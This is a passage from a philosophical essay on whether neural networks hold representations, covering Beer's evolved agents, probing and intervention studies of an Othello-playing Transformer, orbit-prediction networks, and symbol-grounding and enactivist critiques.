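Neural networks are dynamical systems too, since equations describe how their activations change. Wheeler asks why it seems natural to describe them as computing. In a typical connectionist experiment, a researcher supplies an input, activity runs through the network and settles, and the researcher reads the result. Because this process has a clear start and finish, it is easy to treat the first state as an input representation and the last as an output representation.

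Wheeler argues that this tidiness comes from restrictions that researchers impose. They make connections one-way or symmetrical, and they leave out noise and time delays. Real nervous systems are noisy and full of loops. An artificial network that shares these features and controls a body in a changing environment may never settle. Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer, for example, evolved networks that produced a fixed sequence of outputs in response to external signals. Most of the networks' processing happened on the way to an attractor, and they often never reached one because the next signal came first.

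Wheeler accepts that a state that never settles could still carry information. For the state to be a representation, he also requires that some identifiable part of the system use it as a message from another part. Describing the parts as sending messages makes sense when a system divides into modules with well-defined jobs, but he thinks it no longer helps when every part is continually influencing every other. He concludes that networks count as computing over representations only if somebody has deliberately restricted their dynamics.

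The first half of this argument is stronger than the second, which claims that real nervous systems don't divide into suitable modules. That claim is an empirical bet, and Wheeler presents it as one. His conclusion also applies less to artificial networks than it may seem to, because most people now use restricted networks. A language model computes each new token by running activity through its layers in a fixed order, with no loops within a pass and no delays that matter to the result. It is therefore a good candidate for a computational description by Wheeler's test.

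At Sussex, Wheeler's colleagues Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Phil Husbands were building networks of the unrestricted kind. Cliff explains the reasoning behind such work in *Neuroethology, Computational* (1995). Connectionists usually choose the format of a network's inputs and outputs in advance, and so assume that a nervous system is a pipeline of modules that pass data along in those formats. To avoid this assumption, Cliff recommends modelling the whole path from sensors to muscles in an agent whose movements affect what it senses next. This is a way to avoid being misled about what kind of representation there is, and he says explicitly that it is not an argument against representation.

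The Sussex group left most of the design to artificial evolution. A program generates random networks, tests each on a task, and lets the more successful ones contribute more to the next generation, with random changes. Evolution could alter the number of units, the connections between them and parts of the visual system. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach the centre of a circular arena with a black wall and stay there. The group removed the redundant units from one successful network, worked out which visual signals made the robot turn or move, and combined this with a map of what the robot would see from each position. For a wall 15 units high, the resulting model had a single attractor, a tight circle around the centre. Every starting point led to it, so the robot should always succeed, and in tests it did. For a wall only 5 units high, a height not used during evolution,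 the model had two attractors. Both corresponded to success, and the robot again behaved as predicted. These predictions could not have come from analysing the network alone, because the position of the attractors depended on the height of the wall. Wheeler notes, though, that the symmetry of the arena made this analysis possible.

### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses an evolved controller in much more detail. The agent's simulated body is a disc 30 units across that can move only left and right. Objects fall towards it from above, and it has to catch circles, by ending up underneath them, and avoid diamonds. Its eye consists of seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input that is stronger the closer the object is. The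 seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to one another and drive two motor neurons.

The controller is a continuous-time recurrent neural network. "Recurrent" means that its connections form loops, and "continuous-time" means that its neurons change gradually instead of jumping from one value to the next. With b for the bias, each neuron i obeys the equation

τᵢ (dsᵢ/dt) = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + bⱼ)) + Iᵢ

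The state of the neuron is sᵢ, and dsᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing. The sum is the usual weighted input. Each neuron j sends an output through a connection of weight wⱼᵢ, and σ is the same sigmoid function that squeezes activations in NETtalk. The bias bⱼ shifts the point at which a neuron switches on, and the gain gⱼ sets how sharply it does so. Iᵢ is input from outside, which only the sensory neurons receive. If the state stops changing, the left-hand side is zero and sᵢ equals its total input, much as in an ordinary network. Otherwise it moves towards that value at a speed set by the time constant τᵢ. With a time constant of 10, a neuron with steady input covers 63% of the remaining distance in 10 units of time. An object falls 30 units in that time, the full width of a circle, so the neurons can lag well behind what the rays are detecting.

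Beer evolved the weights, biases, time constants and gain. Each network faced 24 falling objects and scored higher the closer it ended up to circles and the farther it ended up from diamonds. Seven of 14 runs with different settings produced agents that averaged over 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials after 80 generations, and 97.08% on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions.

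This agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then swings back and forth beneath it. The swings shrink if the object is a circle, but the agent eventually moves away from a diamond. By changing the shapes, Beer found that the agent responds mostly to width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 33, almost regardless of shape. He also swapped circles for diamonds in mid-fall, and vice versa, to find out when the agent decided, and found no single moment of decision. The agent would be committed to catching at one point, uncommitted a little later, and then committed again, until the response was nearly complete.

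To explain this, Beer calculated how fast the agent would end up moving if an object stayed fixed at each possible position in its view. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops. Because the neurons lag, the agent keeps overshooting the centre, which produces the swings. A circle crosses the midline three times and gets caught in the central region on the fourth approach. Wider objects cut the rays differently, which enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, so a diamond gets pushed out before it can be caught.

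The explanation correctly predicted some odd behaviour. As objects get wider still, the central region should catch them at an earlier crossing, so an agent that avoids ordinary diamonds should catch some much wider ones. The agent did catch diamonds with widths from about 48 to 54, and increasingly again from about 59. Beer also correctly predicted that cutting a specific connection between two interneurons, just as a circle entered the central region on the last swing, would make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle.

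Beer found no circle or corner detectors, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons stood for width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. He concluded that the network does not really "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, which emerges only as the network, the body and the falling object interact. For example, when he held the objects still at a distance of 75, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond, but at a distance of 50 it did the reverse. This doesn't matter in a normal trial, because by the time the object is that close, the agent has already reached the circle or moved away from the diamond.

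This is good evidence that a network can sort objects without having a state for each category, but weaker evidence that nothing in the network represents width. All the sensory signals pass through five interneurons, and the behaviour depends on width, so some information about width must get through them. A statistical procedure might well recover it from their combined activity over time. Beer would say that this is not enough for representation, since he thinks the notion loses its force if it means only an inner state that correlates with something. That is close to Ramsey's view of receptors, and Beer's experiment doesn't give an independent reason to accept it. Beer also analysed just one agent in depth, and noted that nobody had yet checked whether others evolved on the same task work the same way.

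In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015), Beer and Paul Williams analysed a related agent that had to compare the sizes of two objects that fell one after the other. They used information theory, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to trace how information about the sizes flowed through the system and came together in a decision. They also used dynamical systems theory to describe the same decision as the separation of the system's trajectories over time, and proposed a way of relating the two accounts. This makes it hard to treat dynamics and information processing as rival theories of one system, as van Gelder had suggested with his two governors. But they measured information in the statistical sense, which Hutto and Myin distinguish from content.

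### Things that are not there

In Beer's circle-catching task, the object is in view almost the whole time, and the governor never loses contact with the engine. Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer, calls the analysis a "tour de force". But in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Clark and Josefa Toribio had already argued that examples like the governor are the wrong ones for deciding whether minds need representations. They described two other kinds of task as "representation-hungry". The first kind, which includes planning next year's holiday, involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. The second involves properties with no simple physical signature. Someone who picks out all the valuable objects in a room has to treat a banknote and a vase alike, although they share little that the eye could detect directly. Clark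 and Toribio argue that in both cases something inside the system has to take the place of the steady signal from the world that guides the governor.

Beer agrees that his task only begins to address this, but he doesn't accept that responding to something absent requires representation. He argues that any system with internal states can respond to what happened earlier, or carry out a sequence of actions with nothing outside to prompt it, and that every physical system has internal states. The agent that compared two sizes is a mild case of responding to something absent. The first object has gone by the time the second arrives, so something in the agent, whether neural activity or the position of its body, has to preserve a trace of the first one's size. That trace guides behaviour in place of the missing object, which is roughly what Clark and Toribio require of a representation. Beer's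 general point about internal states is correct, but it doesn't show that this particular state isn't a stand-in for the first object.

Mohan Matthen, reviewing Hutto and Myin's book on radical enactivism in 2014, made the case for representation with an example from navigation. An animal that has learned the way from A to B and from A to C can sometimes go straight from B to C, although it has never taken that route. Suppose a pond lies 40 metres north of the nest and a tree 30 metres east. The direct path from the tree to the pond is 50 metres long and points about 37 degrees west of north. That direction follows only from the two learned routes together, so the animal seems to need states that preserve distances and directions and can be combined. Such states would be a structural representation of the kind that Ramsey accepts. However, the argument depends on ruling out simpler explanations,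 such as the animal seeing a familiar hill behind the pond from the tree and walking towards it.

Others doubted that the approach would scale up. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), a reply to Brooks, David Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of activity needs no concepts if a creature's senses are well matched to its tasks. But he argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, or become much simpler with them. Wheeler accepted that the orthodox view might be right about reasoning that involves no continuous interaction with the environment, though he wondered how much of human thought is like that. The method of analysis is also hard to apply to large networks. Beer's agent has 14 neurons, which together with the object's two coordinates make 16 interacting variables, and he could study it only by choosing a few of them at a time. The large trained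 networks that control many of today's robots have millions of times more variables.

Even Brooks's own laboratory built a robot that used a map. Maja Matarić built the robot, called Toto, around 1990, and it could return to places it had visited. As Toto followed walls and corridors, it assigned a small unit of its control system to each landmark and linked the units for neighbouring landmarks. To send it somewhere, Matarić activated the unit for the destination. The activation spread through the links, and Toto used it to choose a direction at each landmark. Toto had no central planner or symbolic description of the building, but its links matched the layout of the landmarks, and it used that match to find its way.

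## What have experiments found inside today's networks?

Randall Beer could analyse his whole circle-catching agent because it had only 14 neurons, but nobody can do that with a language model that has billions of weights. Researchers usually guess that the network represents some property, then test the guess in two ways. In probing, they train a small classifier to read the property from the network's activations. In an intervention, they change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted.

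### Why a readable state may do nothing

To probe a network, a researcher runs many inputs through it, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording with the property of interest, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular. The researcher then trains a separate model, called a probe, to predict the labels from the recordings, leaving the original network unchanged, and tests the probe on recordings not used in training. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest total. A nonlinear probe has hidden units of its own, so it can do more of the computation itself. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, the test score depends on the probe and its data as well as on the network.

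Suppose a tiny network decides whether to recommend an umbrella. One input is 1 when it is raining, and the other is 1 on weekdays. Hidden unit A copies the first input, and hidden unit B copies the second. The output unit multiplies A by 1 and B by 0, then adds the results. A probe can tell from B with 100% accuracy whether it is a weekday, but B has no effect on the recommendation. An intervention can show this, because changing A from 0 to 1 makes the network recommend an umbrella on a dry day, while changing B from 0 to 1 leaves the output the same.

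Language models may contain states like B. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites work arguing that models may be unable to use some of their internal representations for later predictions. Its title indicates that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use such representations.

Probe scores can also mislead about how much information a network has extracted. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The useful figure is then

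(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on a network that pools the results of several scientific studies and has to infer how much the studies really disagree. When the data changed, the probe's score for a key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The network recovered 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score didn't show that the representation was damaged. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims that language models represent geography, truth, their users' demographics, and the state of an Othello board. Some held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

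### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns these methods into a test for representation. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

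A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to remove that information, leave everything else in the activations alone, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural moves the probabilities to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99%, the intervention has probably damaged information about tense.

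Researchers can test for misrepresentation by changing the inner state they suspect of causing a model's mistake and checking whether the mistake goes away. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that an inner state marks "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word.

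No experiment can try every plausible probe or check every other property that an edit might disturb, so Harding treats the evidence as a matter of degree. She offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a full definition, and she ties each verdict to a task that the researcher specifies, which lets her set the grounding problem aside. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to tasks makes claims about it less general and so less explanatory. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. I think many critics of connectionism would call this a loss, since the possibility of error is the usual way to distinguish representations from things like tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but can't misrepresent it.

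### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc has to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out who holds them takes some computation because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

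Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a Transformer on such lists. The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. It received no rules and no picture of the board, and its weights started random, so nothing marked B4 and C4 as neighbours. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only task was to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This second network's error rate was only 0.02%, so memorizing games can't explain the result.

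They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%, while those of nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might be computing the board from traces of the moves. In a control test on an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time, which makes this less likely.

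Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry by changing the labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations represent each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for black and white can't reverse its reading according to whose turn it is. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% for black and white. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

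Suppose the player to move has a disc on E4, the opponent has one on D4, and C4 is empty. C4 is a legal move because it traps D4. If an experimenter changes the network's activations so that they represent D4 as "mine", a disc on C4 no longer traps it, and the network should stop predicting that move unless another line makes it legal. Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72.

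The network does well on Harding's criteria. The probes show that it carries information about the board, and the edits show that it uses this information to predict moves. The edits also seem to have left the rest of the inner board mostly intact, because damage to other squares would often have caused extra errors. Misrepresentation is harder to judge. After an edit, the inner board no longer matches the real game, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in that game. A false representation should have that effect, but the experimenter created this error, whereas Harding's test starts from the network's own mistakes.

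In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move had broken. They leave causal tests to future work, so their results don't show whether correcting the inner board would correct the moves.

### How far the inner board goes

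Other networks give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features.

But the board doesn't explain everything the original network does. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the moves often appeared first. Late in the game most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. The edits still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, which suggests that the network uses both the board and some shortcuts.

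Researchers have also studied how the network updates its board. Cao and colleagues describe work from 2024 that found a neuron that fires after a capturing move and helps flip the captured discs in the inner board. The title of that work describes what the network learned as "a bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says the network first updates its board, then uses it to predict moves. These descriptions can be reconciled, because even a narrow rule such as "if D4 is theirs, E4 is mine and C4 is empty, favour C4" needs something that stands in for those three squares.

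The training data matter too. Li and colleagues also trained a network on most of a set of about 140,000 games that people had played in championships, and tested it on the rest. It made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, an earlier study by Keyon Vafa and others found that this network may predict a move after one sequence of moves but not after another that leads to the same position. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Its inner states look much more like a record of familiar sequences than a board.

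### Predicting orbits without Newton

A network that has learned how some world works should build on that knowledge when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an *inductive bias probe*. They gave a trained network a small extra dataset whose answers depend only on the state of the world, and then examined how it extended the pattern to new cases. In Othello, for example, they assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1. The network should predict the same label for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should not treat lists that lead to different boards as equivalent.

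The Transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike, where 1 is perfect, and one trained only on the new task scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the Othello-trained network scored 0.624 and the other 0.843, so the Othello training had made it worse at this. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, its board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find those moves.

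Their main example was planetary motion. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

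This is strong evidence that good predictions don't imply an inner model of gravity. It is weaker evidence against representation in general, because a network may use a state for its original task but fail to build on that state when trained for another. The results of the Othello edits and the inductive bias probe are therefore compatible.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and a simpler set of orbits, and added noise during training to make the network robust to its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes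 could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), as if the network had fitted an ellipse like Kepler. With only two positions, the probes could instead read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999).

Similar networks can therefore learn different internal models of the same motion, and the one that modeled ellipses predicted better. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not edit the networks' internal states. Their probes could also read the force with an R² of about 0.9 in the network they classify as Keplerian, so their conclusion depends on treating 0.9 as a poor score and 0.999 as a good one.

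### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also produce the right output while being badly organized inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel gives another picture, so it is easy to inspect what the hidden units do.

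The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while a program mutated the networks that generated them. Its hidden units showed symmetrical patterns from the early layers on, and some corresponded to the eyes or the mouth. Changing a single weight could widen the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout in the ordinary way, starting from random weights, to copy the picture. Its output was practically identical, but its hidden patterns were a patchwork with little symmetry before the final layer, and changing its weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

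They call this second kind of interior a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what one mechanism should, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, including in large language models, where they could hamper generalization and further learning.

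There is little evidence that the hypothesis holds for large models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This fits the hypothesis, but we can't tell from a few wrong answers what caused them. The researchers argue that newer models could give the right answers and still be fractured inside, like the network that copied the skull. That is possible, but then right answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it would require looking inside the models.

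Fracture doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of ordinary training. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. This produced more regular patterns in networks that draw pictures. They also tried the method on a Transformer learning modular division, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Such networks often fit their training examples early but solve new problems only much later. With the added reward, the typical network reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as without it.

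A fractured network may still represent things. The network for the copied skull might have one state for the left eye and another for the right, and each might do its job. But the network lacks a single mechanism that it can reuse. This flaw is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about structure than to Ramsey's complaint that the states merely respond.

### What is left of the sceptic's case

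Harding's criteria alone won't persuade Ramsey, because the firing pin of a gun comes close to meeting them. The pin's position carries information about the trigger, and the gun uses that information, since it won't fire without the pin. If the pin slips forward by itself, the result is something like an error, and pushing it back would correct it. The working definition of a "world model" in *MetaOthello* (2026) is weaker still. It requires only an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data, so a successful probe provides most of the evidence needed.

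The Othello edits show more than this, because changing the state for one square alters which other squares the network treats as legal, as the rules dictate given the rest of the inner board. This works even for boards that could never have occurred in training. These results are hard to explain without mentioning the board, just as Ramsey couldn't explain how his toy car stays on the road without mentioning that its groove has the road's shape. The network never has access to the board itself, so its states also stand in for something absent, which is what Clark and Toribio thought representations were needed for. A sceptic can still describe the inner board as 64 relays, one for each square, that feed a set of rules. That description may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the relays work together as they do.

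Other results support the sceptic better. The championship network treats identical boards inconsistently and the orbit network's laws of force shift, as one would expect if both networks were collections of shortcuts that work on familiar data. Shortcuts probably also explain why the moves appear before the board late in a game. These failures also make it harder to generalize from Othello to language models, whose training text is much less tidy than 20 million random games.

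Philosophers draw conclusions of different strengths from these results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) both hold that the Othello network has an internal model of the game. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network has acquired a representation of the board that plays a part in its predictions, but denies that calling this a world model justifies any broader claim about understanding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing the world is a matter of carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from doing so.

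Probes and edits cannot establish that condition. Hutto and Myin accept that inner states can carry information and guide behaviour, but ask what makes such a state true or false. If editing the network's internal board state leads to illegal moves, this shows that the state caused a failure. Hutto and Myin could accept that without calling the state false. These experiments also cannot settle what the state is about. The same directions in the network's activations would predict the same moves whether they stood for discs on a board, which the network has never encountered, or only for a pattern in lists of 60 tokens.

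## What is a network without a body said to lack?

The Othello network has received only lists of moves, which raises the question of what connects its inner states to discs on a board, apart from the researchers who interpret them. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) is the classic statement of this difficulty. Harnad was criticizing symbolic programs, and he proposed neural networks as part of the solution.

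### Harnad's dictionary

A symbolic program manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad begins with the Chinese room, an argument about such programs that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Suppose a computer answers messages in Chinese so well that nobody can tell it from a Chinese speaker. Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand, taking in strings of Chinese characters and handing back the strings that the rules prescribe. He knows no Chinese, and following the rules doesn't teach him any. Since the computer does nothing more than this, Harnad concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either, and that its symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only for the people who read them.

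Critics have long replied that the whole system, including the rules, might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Harnad's example avoids that dispute. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters. An adult might just manage it, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, but they already knew a language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks that a purely symbolic mind would have to learn its *first* language this way, and that nobody could do so.

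Defenders of symbolic programs, such as Jerry Fodor, answered that the symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is most of the problem, and that the learner would hardly need the dictionary's definitions if each one came with such a connection.

Harnad's solution starts with the senses. An *iconic representation* is an analog copy of the pattern that a thing produces on a sense organ, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. A system can lay one copy over another to measure how different two sights are. But it can't yet identify which of them are horses, because views of horses shade into views of mules and donkeys. To do so, it needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever might be confused with them. Harnad uses a neural network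 to learn these features. The network receives the copies, along with feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it names them correctly. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to the senses in this way, the system can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and somebody who has never seen a zebra could use the definition to recognize one.

Harnad therefore needed both networks and symbols. He agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks alone could not combine names into statements, and he thought symbols alone were not connected to things. But his solution depends on what goes into the network. NETtalk's input code was as arbitrary as any symbol, and so are a language model's tokens. On this account, a language model is in the same position as the dictionary's reader.

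Harnad explains which things a symbol picks out better than he explains why picking them out amounts to meaning them. A categorical representation of horses is a state that horses reliably cause, which Ramsey calls a receptor. Harnad accepts that such a state doesn't yet mean anything, any more than a camera's image does, and he expects meaning to come from combining the names into statements. It isn't obvious why combining them should help. If "horse" is just a reliable response to horses, "horse & stripes" may be just a reliable response to zebras. Harnad answers that a system which can tell apart, name and describe everything its symbols refer to has passed the best test available, though he admits that passing it doesn't guarantee anything about subjective meaning.

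### Seeing as exploration

Harnad thinks a very limited body would do for a start: a fixed camera, a series of horses and donkeys to look at, and someone to name them. Other theorists require more, but they disagree about what. Some think a system has to move and learn how its movements change what it senses. Others stress the particular build of a body, which can handle tasks that programmers usually assign to the mind. Still others think the body must be alive, because a living body has something to lose. The differences matter in practice, since engineers already connect networks to cameras and motors but have not made a living network.

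*A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) makes the case for movement by treating seeing as a way of exploring. It imagines engineers remotely steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables. The screens stop making sense and the levers no longer do what they used to. The engineers can still work out the new connections by pressing each lever and watching what changes. O'Regan and Noë think a brain faces the same task, because nothing about a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye and not the ear. Signals from the two senses differ in how they change with movement. A blink interrupts the signals from the eyes but doesn't affect hearing, while turning the head changes the delay between the signals from the two ears. They call these regularities *sensorimotor contingencies*.

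Shapes have regularities of their own. If the eye moves along a very long straight line, the same receptors stay on its image, so the signal to the brain doesn't change, whereas moving off the line changes the signal drastically. This would be true even if the fibres of the optic nerve were in a random order, so a perceiver could detect straightness without first decoding the signal.

O'Regan and Noë argue that seeing takes more than receiving signals. When a missile chasing a plane turns left, the plane's image shifts to the right, and the guidance system has to allow for this. They say a working system has "mastery" of such changes. A broken one may still receive images from its camera, but it no longer uses them properly. For visual awareness, they add, a system, living or not, must also use its mastery in thinking and planning.

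O'Regan and Noë's theory is about seeing, and it is hard to say what it implies for a word like "seven". It also keeps more representation than it appears to. They deny that the brain builds a picture of the world, since the world is there to be looked at. But they also say the brain extracts the laws by which a shape distorts, and that these laws code the shape. When somebody puts on new glasses, the old laws give the wrong expectations for a while. A state that codes shape and can be wrong about it seems to be a representation, though not a pictorial one.

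A language model has a loop of sorts, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. But the loop returns only what the model has written, so it provides no new information about how a cup looks from the other side.

### Build and skill

The physical design of some bodies removes the need for computation that their movement seems to require. Around 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer built mechanical legs that walked down a gentle slope without a motor or a controller. Gravity and the build of the legs produced the gait. A network controlling legs like these would have much less to compute than one that had to calculate the angle of every joint.

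In 1945, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty noted that a practised typist can hit the right keys without being able to say where they are. He described this skill as knowledge in the hands. Hubert Dreyfus drew on him in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), written when programmers were trying to write down common sense as facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that much of common sense is bodily know-how, which no list of facts contains.

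Dreyfus recognized that networks escape part of this criticism, because they learn skills from examples without explicit rules. But any set of examples fits many possible rules, and in 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. Language models seem to count against that prediction, at least for text. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the possible explanation that training on so much text supplies much of the background Dreyfus thought was missing. If so, human bodies still matter to what the models can do, through the people who wrote the text.

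### A ready-made world

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch criticized connectionism more directly in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the book that introduced the enactive approach. They argued that connectionists had given up symbols but kept the old idea of representation. Connectionists still judged a network's overall state by how well it corresponded to properties of the world, and they assumed that those properties already existed. NETtalk illustrates this, because its designers fixed the sound features and the correct answers in advance.

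Varela, Thompson and Rosch held instead that creatures and their worlds shape each other. Colour was one of their main examples. Flowers and the eyes of bees evolved together, so the colours of flowers were not simply there for bees to detect. On this view, a cognitive system works well by becoming part of an existing world, as young animals do, or by helping to shape a new one, rather than by having inner states that match the facts.

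Dennett (1993), in *Review of F. Varela, E. Thompson and E. Rosch, The Embodied Mind*, admired the book but doubted that it called for a revolution. He agreed that colours and colour vision evolved together. But looking at a flower doesn't change its colour, so a scientist who studies how a bee sees can treat the colour as fixed. He made a similar complaint about Brooks's robots, the book's model of good research. He expected that explaining more complicated creatures would again require something very like representation. Treating the environment as fixed seems right for flowers but less convincing for a conversation or a game of football, where each move changes within seconds what the other side has to respond to.

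### Something to lose

Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, later connected the approach more closely with biology by linking Varela's work on conscious experience to *autopoiesis*, the process by which a cell keeps producing its own parts, including its membrane. Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only for something with a metabolism that can use it. Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo use the term *sense-making* for the way parts of an organism's surroundings become good or bad for it because it has to keep itself going, and the way it acts accordingly. A language model does not have to do anything to go on existing, so on this view nothing in its input can matter to it.

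Thompson cares more about how a system is organized than what it is made of. When a reader of his blog post *The Embodied Mind: An Introduction* asked whether a building could qualify, he answered that an autonomous system has to be precarious and consist of processes that sustain one another. He saw no reason why a building couldn't be like that, though nobody is close to constructing one.

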